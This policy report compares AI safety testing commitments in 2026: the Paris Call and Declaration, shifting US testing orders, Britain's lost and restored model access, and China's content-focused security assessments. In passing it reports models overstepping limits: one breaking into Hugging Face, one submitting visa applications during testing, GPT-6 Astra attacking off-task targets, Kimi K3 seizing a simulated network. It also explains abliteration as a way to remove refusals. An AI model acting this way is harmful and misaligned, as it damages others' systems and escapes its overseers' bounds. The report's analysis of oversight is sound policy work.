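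Press reports and official pages give different lists of signatories. BetaKit listed six governments and ten companies, as did the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which warned that the list was still changing. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese developer Sakana AI is only on the Canadian list.

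The Dutch list is the later one, but its nine governments are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). Whoever compiled the Dutch list may have copied the attendance list, so Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone should confirm their signatures before anyone relies on them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

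The Declaration is much clearer than the Call about which risks matter. Governments, researchers and developers undertook to build a common evaluation framework that pays particular attention to all the severe risks a testing condition would cover, from weapons and cyber misuse to loss of control. The signatories also recognised that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable, though they gave it no task. Only four of the nine governments on the Dutch list (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) have their own seat in the Network.

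### The developers' promises

The developers made four main promises, with different qualifications.

- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. This promise has no qualifying words, but also no deadline and no stated audience.
- They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".
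- They will put in place ways to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use.
- They are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

The qualifications on independent evaluation matter most for a testing condition. Suppose a signatory has never let outsiders test its models, and its own staff find that a new model is good at breaking into company networks. It could publish that finding, release the model without an outside test, and claim to have kept its promise because outside testing was not among its "existing practices". The company would have no such excuse under the September Call, but only political leaders signed the Call, while the companies signed the text with the exceptions.

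The shutdown promise goes further than the Call in one respect. The Call asks for tests before deployment, but the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. A requirement to test before release could miss a similar incident, whereas a working shutdown mechanism during training and internal use might limit the damage. The words "within their control" exclude copies of an open-weight model that other people run. Developers only acknowledged the risk that users remove safeguards from such models, for example by abliteration, which deletes the part of a model's internal processing that makes it refuse harmful requests.

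In a more demanding sentence, all the signatories undertook to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This has force only where an authority has set a standard. Most of the authorities with power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the United States did not sign. The European Commission has power over their models in the EU, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that no official EU representatives took part in the meeting.

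In the Dutch and Canadian texts, policymakers only "recognize the need" for laws clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm, although ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported that they had committed to clarifying it. Their firmest promise was to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. They also agreed to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism for serious incidents would help.

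The official texts differ on the word "verification", which matters to a coalition. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list it among the areas where signatories want immediate results. The Canadian version leaves it out, perhaps because Ottawa published an earlier draft.

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak because it set no shared risk limits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The complaint seems right, because without a limit, two evaluators could agree on exactly what a model can do and still disagree about whether its developer should release it. Shared limits would be hard to negotiate in a day, though, so it is reasonable to develop a common evaluation method first.

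### The texts compared

None of these documents is legally binding, so the third column shows whom each text asks to act.

| Text | Testing duty | Whom it addresses | Verifier | Signatories | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Developers' responsibility for safety includes testing | Developers, none of which signed | None | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None |
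| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | None | No one, on testing | None | 61 countries on the later count, including China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None for severe risks | No one, on testing | None | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Mandatory tests before deployment, and independent evaluation | Companies, none of which signed | Qualified evaluators, and possibly an international institution later | 20 states and the European Commission | None |
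| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Support for independent evaluation "where appropriate", with no duty to test before release | Governments and developers that signed | National authorities and independent evaluators | 9 governments (6 on the Canadian list) and 9 companies | None |

The United States and China have both signed two of the five, and neither of those would require anyone to test a model before release.

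### From a signature to an entry term

Governments could sign any of these texts without doing anything first. Sierra Leone did not need a testing institute to join the Paris Declaration. Mistral could sign it even though the Future of Life Institute's panel had given the company an F for risk assessment. Both 2026 texts remain open to any new signatory that agrees with them. A coalition that accepted a signature as proof of testing would therefore not find out what laws or testers the applicant had.

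Openness suits a political declaration, which is meant to attract as many signatories as possible, but an entry term is meant to turn some applicants away. Adding conditions to the Paris Declaration now would probably drive off some of the governments and companies that have just signed it, so a coalition would do better to write its own rule and borrow the useful parts of the declaration.

The list of risks is the most useful part because nine governments and several leading developers have apparently accepted it. The coalition could then remove the exceptions and require an independent test for those risks before the release of any model above a set threshold. It would also have to set a deadline for applicants to have this rule in force, since the French communiqué contained no timetable, according to the Libnanews report on the Paris meeting.

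The public repository planned in the Declaration would hold non-sensitive findings in a standard format and could supply some of the evidence. Signatories suggested including test protocols and stress-test results, which would let assessors see how an applicant's institute works before visiting. Assessors would still need confidential access to the findings on weapons and cyberattack.

### Did Paris end the agreement?

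The countries at Bletchley agreed on a description of the risks, which the 2025 Paris summit dropped, but they had never agreed to require tests. The case that Paris ended an international agreement on testing is therefore weaker than the summit's critics suggest. The Network's members kept running joint exercises in the meantime.

By November 2026, the leaders of eight of the Network's ten members had signed the Call or the Paris Declaration if the Dutch list is right, or six if the Canadian list is right. South Korea and the United States had signed neither. On the Dutch list, 13 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley had signed at least one of the two. Some of the other 15 may still join the Call, which was less than two months old.

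The agreement mostly moved to smaller groups, but it lost the United States and China, the countries that matter most for testing. Neither has signed either of the 2026 texts, although the American government backed testing at Bletchley. The signatories have jurisdiction over Cohere, Mistral and a few Emirati developers. A coalition of these countries could test the leading American models only if the developers agreed, or if members made testing a condition of selling in their markets.

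The smaller groups are not yet stable either. Only five states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands) are on the official lists of both 2026 texts. Germany, Kenya and Singapore signed the Call but not the Declaration, while France did the reverse. A founding group would need to know which of these states would accept a binding duty, and that isn't clear from the two texts.

Britain will have the next large opportunity when it takes the G20 presidency in 2027. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) puts AI at the top of its agenda and mentions work on international standards. Because the United States and China are both G20 members, a text that every member signs will probably leave out mandatory testing. Britain could instead use the meeting to bring together a smaller group of governments willing to require it.

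## How the United States changed its own testing regime

Most leading developers are American, so a coalition that requires testing would want the United States among its founders, who would write the entry rules. But between October 2023 and November 2026 the US government imposed a reporting duty and revoked it, renamed its testing institute twice, and cut off a close ally's early access to new models before restoring it. An applicant could reasonably ask how long an American commitment to testing would last.

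### From a reporting duty to voluntary agreements

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected it, and how it performed in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president demand information from industry. In January 2024, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies were about to start sending in results. The order required companies to report their tests but not to run any, so a company that had done little testing had few results to submit.

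In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Few if any models had passed the threshold by then, so the government lost little information at the time. But the revocation ended a federal reporting requirement that would have covered the larger models of 2026.

The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of president. In August 2024 it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, and late that year it tested a model from each company jointly with the British institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST, its parent agency, he told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and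 to help industry write voluntary standards. Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks remained part of its work. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists later agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the total to five.

Meanwhile the administration tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* (2026) treats the 2026 testing order as building on that one. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's duties stayed in force, but Congress could override them. In a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress did so before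 federal tests were ready, the country would have neither state duties nor federal tests.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 alarmed officials in Washington. Trump planned to sign an order in May that would have given the government up to 90 days to review advanced models, but called off the signing because he worried the order would weaken the American lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. The order he signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and cut the period to 30 days.

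*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or approval.

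The process covers only cyber capabilities, not weapons or loss of control. The White House finished the framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, but they hardly apply to the timetable or the procedure. Foreign assessors could not currently tell whether the US tests what it would ask applicants to test.

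Developers were already giving the government models to test. In a July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that testing had begun before the framework was complete and that companies needed a more consistent process (Lehane, 2026). It is also unclear how free a company is to refuse. The Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic has sued to overturn the label. A company in that position has good reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

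The institute has become weaker. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the institute now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring more influence and money.

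### The accord and the new task force

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until early February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology.

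Five days later the task force told companies that they must report and fix security incidents involving their models. The instruction followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had submitted visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). On 17 October the task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), so the duty may not yet have a legal basis.

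| Measure | What developers do | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Report training runs above 10^26 operations, and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Agreements with the institute, from August 2024 | Give access to new models before release | Voluntary; five developers |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Give access for up to 30 days, for cyber tests | Voluntary; framework not public in September |
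| White House accord, September 2026 | Adopt internal controls and accept outside audits | Voluntary |
| Task force statement, October 2026 | Report and fix security incidents | Called mandatory, with no stated penalty |

Federal testers probably see more models now than they did in 2024, and the NSA can test hacking skills that a civilian institute could not safely handle. But developers no longer have a federal duty to report test results, and outsiders see much less of what the testers find. An entry term relies on both mandatory reporting and outside access to findings as evidence, so the United States would find it harder to meet its own coalition's entry term in 2026 than in 2024, even if its testers have improved.

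### Britain loses early access and gets it back

Britain's AISI needs developers' consent to test their models, and most of the developers it works with are American. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to certain American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

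Politico then reported that the reason was a White House request. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

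It is hard to tell whether the policy was as consistent as the official claimed. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. The Americans may have finished with Astra by then or not yet made the request. AISI later reported that Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, had attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of simulated runs. Other governments would want to know that, and might not have found out if AISI had waited its turn.

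Formally, the White House asked only to get access to models first. But if a developer gives the US government 30 days and releases the model on day 31, Britain has no time to test it before release unless the developer delays the launch, which no rule required. According to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of Politico's account, companies had to choose between shutting out AISI and annoying the White House. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

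The timing was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations proposing a leading role for AISI. His officials played down the effect and said the two countries were working closely together.

On 11 October, less than three weeks after the story broke, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day and credited a summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*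 reports. He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

Mutual recognition would spread this problem to other states. If Kenya had met its coalition duties by relying on British results, it would have had no result for Mythos 5.1, though neither country had done anything wrong. The gap would have mattered little while only American organisations could use the model, but the request also covered OpenAI, whose models people use almost everywhere.

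### Britain and the European Union

Britain has also changed course, though less than the United States. In February 2025 the government renamed its institute and dropped its research on bias and free speech. The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill to introduce them, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. Because no law requires AISI's tests, a minister could end them without a vote.

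The EU has the law that Britain lacks, but it has postponed part of it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that came into force six days earlier moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models, which a testing condition would rely on, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on schedule.

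The change was also predictable, because the European Commission had proposed it in November 2025 and both the European Parliament and member governments had to agree. By contrast, Britain learned about the American request when AISI did not get a model.

### Why an applicant might discount the promise

A sceptical applicant could argue as follows.

1. We pay for a testing law, staff and lost trade when we join.
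2. The founders can drop their own testing later.
3. The entry terms apply only to newcomers, so nobody will stop them.
4. We should therefore treat the founders' promise as worth much less than they claim.

Applicants pay early, but they do not lose all of that money if a founder backs out. A trained tester can still examine the models that a country's hospitals use, and a parliament can repeal a law. Trade costs are harder to recover. If a state stops buying cheap Chinese models to satisfy a coalition, it may have to rebuild its systems around American ones, and switching back would cost as much again. The argument is therefore stronger against proposals that require members to restrict imports, such as the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, than against a plain duty to test.

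The American record supports the claim that founders can reverse their commitments. Trump ended the 2023 duty with a signature. But government testers kept testing throughout, and the changes of 2026 mostly increased federal testing. Whichever party is in power, officials want to know whether a model can break into their own networks. An applicant can be fairly confident that the United States will keep testing American models for cyber risks. It has less reason to expect Washington to share its findings, let other governments test the same models, or keep testing for risks that seem less urgent.

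The founders decide whether the terms bind only newcomers. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states may keep nuclear weapons, while all other members must forgo them. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it also accepted obligations that founding members did not have. The aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies, by contrast, review their founders as well.

These cases also show that applicants may join despite unequal terms. Nearly every state joined the nuclear treaty because each gained from its neighbours' restraint, and China accepted unequal terms because it wanted secure access to export markets. Doubts about the founders make membership less valuable, so an applicant has to decide whether the remaining benefits justify joining.

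The model of joining from the chip proposals can show how much this matters. There, joining paid if V0 + ΔV·c exceeded C + p·F, where c is the share of frontier capacity that the coalition covers and verifies. Suppose there is now a probability r that the founders abandon testing and that the benefit of coverage disappears. The required coverage becomes

c > (C + p·F − V0) / (ΔV·(1 − r))

With the same invented values as before (V0 = 2, ΔV = 10, C = 4, F = 20 and p = 0.05), an applicant that trusts the founders completely needs coverage of 0.3. If it sees a 50% chance that they will reverse, it needs 3 / (10 × 0.5) = 0.6. Unreliable tests raised the required coverage to the same level, so distrust of the founders can do as much damage. The formula overstates the effect of distrust in one respect, because one founder's reversal would not normally end the whole coalition. It may understate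 the effect in another, since an applicant that doubts the founders will also spend money on alternatives. When Narayan announced the restored access, he also argued that Britain should develop more technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

### Auditing the founders first

Founders could submit to an audit and publish the results before anyone else applies. They would then take on the burden first, and applicants could see what the founders do in practice. An audit in November 2026 would probably find something missing at each of the most likely founders.

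| | Legal duty on developers | Government testers | Access to new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal duty to test | A $10 million institute without a permanent director, plus classified tests by the NSA | By agreement with five developers |
| Britain | None | More than 100 technical staff | By agreement, which an American request interrupted |
| European Union | Evaluation and incident reporting, with fines | An AI Office that pays less than the British institute | By legal request |

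Audits can change a founding member's behaviour, but the change may not last. The United States helped to found FATF, the anti-money-laundering body. In 2016 FATF's reviewers failed it on the rule that authorities should be able to find out who really owns a company. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the rating in 2024. The higher rating did not stop the next government from undoing the reform in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted all American companies from the law.

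### Promising not to weaken the rules

To prevent this, trade agreements include clauses that forbid a member to weaken its labour or environmental laws to attract trade or investment. The United States, Mexico and Canada agreed to such clauses, as did Britain and the EU after Brexit.

The clauses are hard to enforce. In 2010 the United States opened a case against Guatemala for weak enforcement of its labour laws, under a trade agreement that required it to enforce them effectively. In 2017 the arbitrators found enforcement failures, but ruled that the United States had not proved a recurring pattern that affected trade. The later agreement with Mexico and Canada presumes that a failure affects trade unless the accused government shows otherwise. An AI coalition should leave out the trade test, because a badly tested model is dangerous whether or not anyone exports it.

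The clause would also have to cover more than laws and regulations. If it were limited to those, it would have covered the January 2025 revocation but not the September request, which changed no law. Members should therefore promise not to obstruct another member's testers when a developer is willing to let them in. They could allow the developer's own government a short head start, say two weeks, provided that the other testers get at least as long before release. They would need a right to replace tests that have become too easy, or the clause would preserve obsolete methods.

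Governments would still insist on a national security exception, as they do in trade agreements, and the White House justified its September request on security grounds. The coalition could at least require a member that uses the exception to notify the others, name the model and set an end date. This rule would not have prevented the request, but Britain would have learned of it before the press reported it.

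### Making benefits depend on current practice

A coalition could also check every member each year, including founders, and make chip supplies or recognition of a member's test results depend on its latest check. But other members would be very unlikely to cut off the United States, for the same reason that no government downgraded the American aviation regulator after the 737 MAX crashes.

If a founder stopped testing or sharing access, releasing applicants from some of their own obligations would be easier than punishing the founder, because it would not require a vote against a superpower. But if the release covered testing duties, one founder's lapse would reduce testing everywhere, just when other states needed more of it. The release should probably cover only trade restrictions, whose costs are also the hardest for applicants to recover. A state could then resume buying from outsiders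 but would still have to test what it bought.

Founders could also limit the entry terms to what all of them already do. That would be fair, but it would produce a very weak condition in 2026. The United States, Britain and the EU could then demand a testing law from applicants only after Congress and the British Parliament had each passed one. They could demand pre-release tests by government staff only after the Commission had shown that its AI Office can carry them out.

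## China's generative AI security assessments

China has required security assessments of many public AI services since August 2023, and companies have taken more than 1,200 services through the process. The United States and Britain have no national law that makes developers test a model before release, so a coalition that required only that its members make assessment compulsory would admit China and exclude two of its likeliest founders. But Chinese officials mostly assess whether a service produces content that Chinese law forbids, which has little to do with severe risks.

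### Which services need an assessment

The basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an interface that other software can call.

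Article 17 requires a security assessment only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could influence what many people think or get them to act together. Regulators interpret this broadly, so a general-purpose chatbot open to the public will normally need an assessment.

Companies that build on someone else's model have an easier route. If an app calls a model already on the national list, the app's provider registers with the local CAC office instead and must show users which model the app runs on.

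### From self-assessment to approval

A company that wants to launch its own model goes through roughly these steps.

1. It tests the service against the national standard, or hires an outside firm to do so, and writes an assessment report.
2. It sends the report to the CAC office in its province, along with supporting material such as its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
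3. The provincial office checks the file, tries out the service and passes the application to the national CAC.
4. The national CAC does its own review. If it is satisfied, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.
5. After launch, the company monitors the service, reports illegal content and repeats its own assessment after important updates. Officials can inspect it and ask about its training data and algorithms.

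This procedure works in practice as an approval, although its Chinese name means "filing". The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting batches of questions to companies' models and that the process could take months.

Article 17 does not specify that the security assessment must come before launch, though the CAC treats it that way. The article also requires companies to register their algorithms under rules from 2022, which give them ten working days after launch to do so. A coalition that looked only at the text could therefore miss that companies face a pre-release duty in practice.

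The Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the latest totals. Earlier totals are in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

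| Date | Services on the national list | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color points out that these totals are not counts of models or companies. They also include only successful applications, and the CAC does not publish how many services it turned down, so the totals can't be used to judge how strict it is.

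Chinese officials added 497 generative AI services in the first ten months of 2026, about 50 a month. Britain's AISI could not examine 50 services a month as thoroughly as it examined Claude Mythos Preview. The Chinese procedure can handle this volume because it relies on standard questions and sampled answers.

### The national standard

The questions and pass marks come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect in November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a technical document that a standards committee published in February 2024. The "T" in its number means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but officials use it when they review applications, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped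 draft it.

It lists 31 risks in five groups, and companies must write a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
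| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failure in sensitive uses | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions. The whole bank must have at least 2,000, so a company can choose the topics of the other 870. The company also needs two smaller banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

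| Test | Size of bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 answers checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% threshold applies to what the model writes before the company's filters remove anything, so it is harder to reach than it looks. The last test stops companies from passing by making their models refuse anything sensitive. For example, a model has to answer ordinary questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. Evaluators of severe risks could also test for excessive refusals, since a model that refuses every question about biology would look safe but be useless to doctors.

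Companies must also update all three banks at least once a month. A coalition could copy that rule to keep its own tests from becoming too easy.

Each company writes its own test questions, so one that scores 96% may simply have an easier question bank than one that scores 91%. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, includes a note expressing doubt about how far regulators can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

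An average score is also a poor test for rare but severe dangers. Suppose officials added 50 questions about making weapons to a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 24 of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 24 and acceptable answers to the rest would score 97.6% and pass easily. The refusal test is stricter, but not by enough. If officials added 20 weapons questions to the refusal bank (its minimum for each risk), a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would refuse 96% and still pass. Severe risks would need their own pass marks.

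### What the assessment leaves out

The Interim Measures exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without any assessment. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model, would also fall outside these rules.

The rules also do not cover services that a Chinese company offers only abroad, which foreign governments would care about most. It is doubtful whether publishing a model's weights counts as providing a service. People in other countries can run Moonshot's Kimi K3 whether or not Chinese officials have approved an app based on it.

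The 31 risks do not include loss of control, or help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. An assessor could probably include a question about bomb-making under terrorism, or under the catch-all for other illegal content, but would learn only what the model is willing to write. The tests in GB/T 45654 would not have revealed that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a simulated corporate network.

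CSET's *Translation Snapshot* concludes that China's AI standards stem from its leaders' concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It adds that the standards committee has become less transparent and often publishes documents late, which would make assessors' work harder.

### Chinese work on severe risks

Chinese institutions study severe risks mostly outside the approval procedure. In September 2025, China's national cyber emergency centre and the standards committee that issued TC260-003 published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The framework warns that AI could make knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It recommends precautions for developers and users but does not require companies to pass any test.

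China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 around the time of the Paris summit. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. So far it seems to have mainly represented China in discussions abroad. Unlike the CAC, it cannot block a release, but the CAC's published tests do not cover severe risks. The two bodies have some contact, since Tsinghua helped draft the national standard.

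The most detailed Chinese test results come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested recent frontier models for seven risks, including cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattack. The laboratory said that most models might have passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, but that it needed more detailed work to be sure.

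This is the kind of evidence a coalition would want, and the laboratory published an inconvenient finding about biology. But the tests were a research project, much like the Network's joint exercises, and no company had to wait for the results before releasing a model. The results are now well over a year old.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 that included red-teaming. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, but none appeared on METR's December 2025 list of developers with published safety frameworks. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had tested its models for dangers such as self-replication and cyberattack, but DeepSeek has not published the results.

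Support for pre-release testing is growing among Chinese experts. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would also set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. The report reflects only the views of the people who wrote it.

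A general AI law could make such tests compulsory. The state planning commission wants to speed up work on one, according to the July 2026 bulletin of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The bulletin also records a campaign in which the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, which shows that officials can enforce AI rules on a large scale.

### A testing condition, line by line

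A reasonable testing condition would require each state to make testing for severe risks compulsory before release, have an independent evaluator carry it out, and share the results with other members.

| Requirement | What China does | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Companies must get approval for public services that could influence opinion, but not for internal, research or foreign-only use | Partly |
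| Before release | Companies get approval before a public launch in practice, and reassess their own models after important updates | Mostly |
| Covers severe risks | Companies test for 31 risks, none of which is weapons help, cyberattack or loss of control | No |
| Independent evaluator | Companies test first, then provincial and national officials do their own checks | Partly |
| Results shared abroad | The CAC publishes the names of approved services but not their results | No |

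The fourth line is the hardest to judge. Unlike METR and AISI, CAC officials do not depend on a developer's goodwill for access. They are not independent of the government, but neither is AISI. The main difficulty is that the CAC is also China's internet censor. Its staff are experienced at judging political content, but a coalition would have no reason to assume that they can judge a cyberattack test.

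Sharing assessment results abroad may require a change in the law. Article 19 of the Interim Measures forbids officials involved in assessments from leaking state or commercial secrets or unlawfully giving them to others. Beijing could presumably authorise an exchange, but a regulator who sent a report abroad without authorisation would be taking a serious risk.

The United States would have nearly the opposite results. It has no federal duty to test, but its testers examine severe risks, above all cyberattack. Both countries would fail at least one requirement, so a coalition could not judge them by counting passes. It would have to decide which requirements are essential. Coverage of severe risks must be one of them, because the entry condition exists to address those risks.

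### Three possible verdicts

China's best argument for equivalence is that a coalition should judge regulators rather than their lists of test questions, as Trager and colleagues proposed. The CAC already decides which models the public can use and could quickly add questions about weapons, whereas the US government would need developers' consent or a new law to do the same. Chinese officials may also test for severe risks in secret. The US government classifies its cyber benchmark, so the absence of such tests from China's public standard is weak evidence that China doesn't run them.

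To accept this argument, the coalition's assessors would have to see the confidential tests, or at least a record of officials delaying or changing a release because of a severe risk.

**Equivalent with added tests.** China would keep its procedure and also test its most capable models for severe risks. Each risk would need its own pass mark, as the weapons example shows. The tests would also have to cover open-weight releases and services sold only abroad. Members of the China AI Safety and Development Association could run the tests, and the CAC could refuse to approve a model until it had their report.

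China could probably do this faster than most applicants, since it already has the legal power and the researchers. It should put the details in a short technical document that the committee can revise every few months, not in a national standard. The 2024 technical document took 21 months to become a national standard in force, and cyber tests go out of date much faster than that.

Kimi K3 would be a good model for a trial because British and American testers have already measured it, and Chinese testers can run the same weights. If AISI lent the Chinese testers its simulated network and they measured an average close to 17 of the 32 steps, the coalition would have direct evidence that they can do this testing. If their result was very different, the two teams could compare transcripts to find out why.

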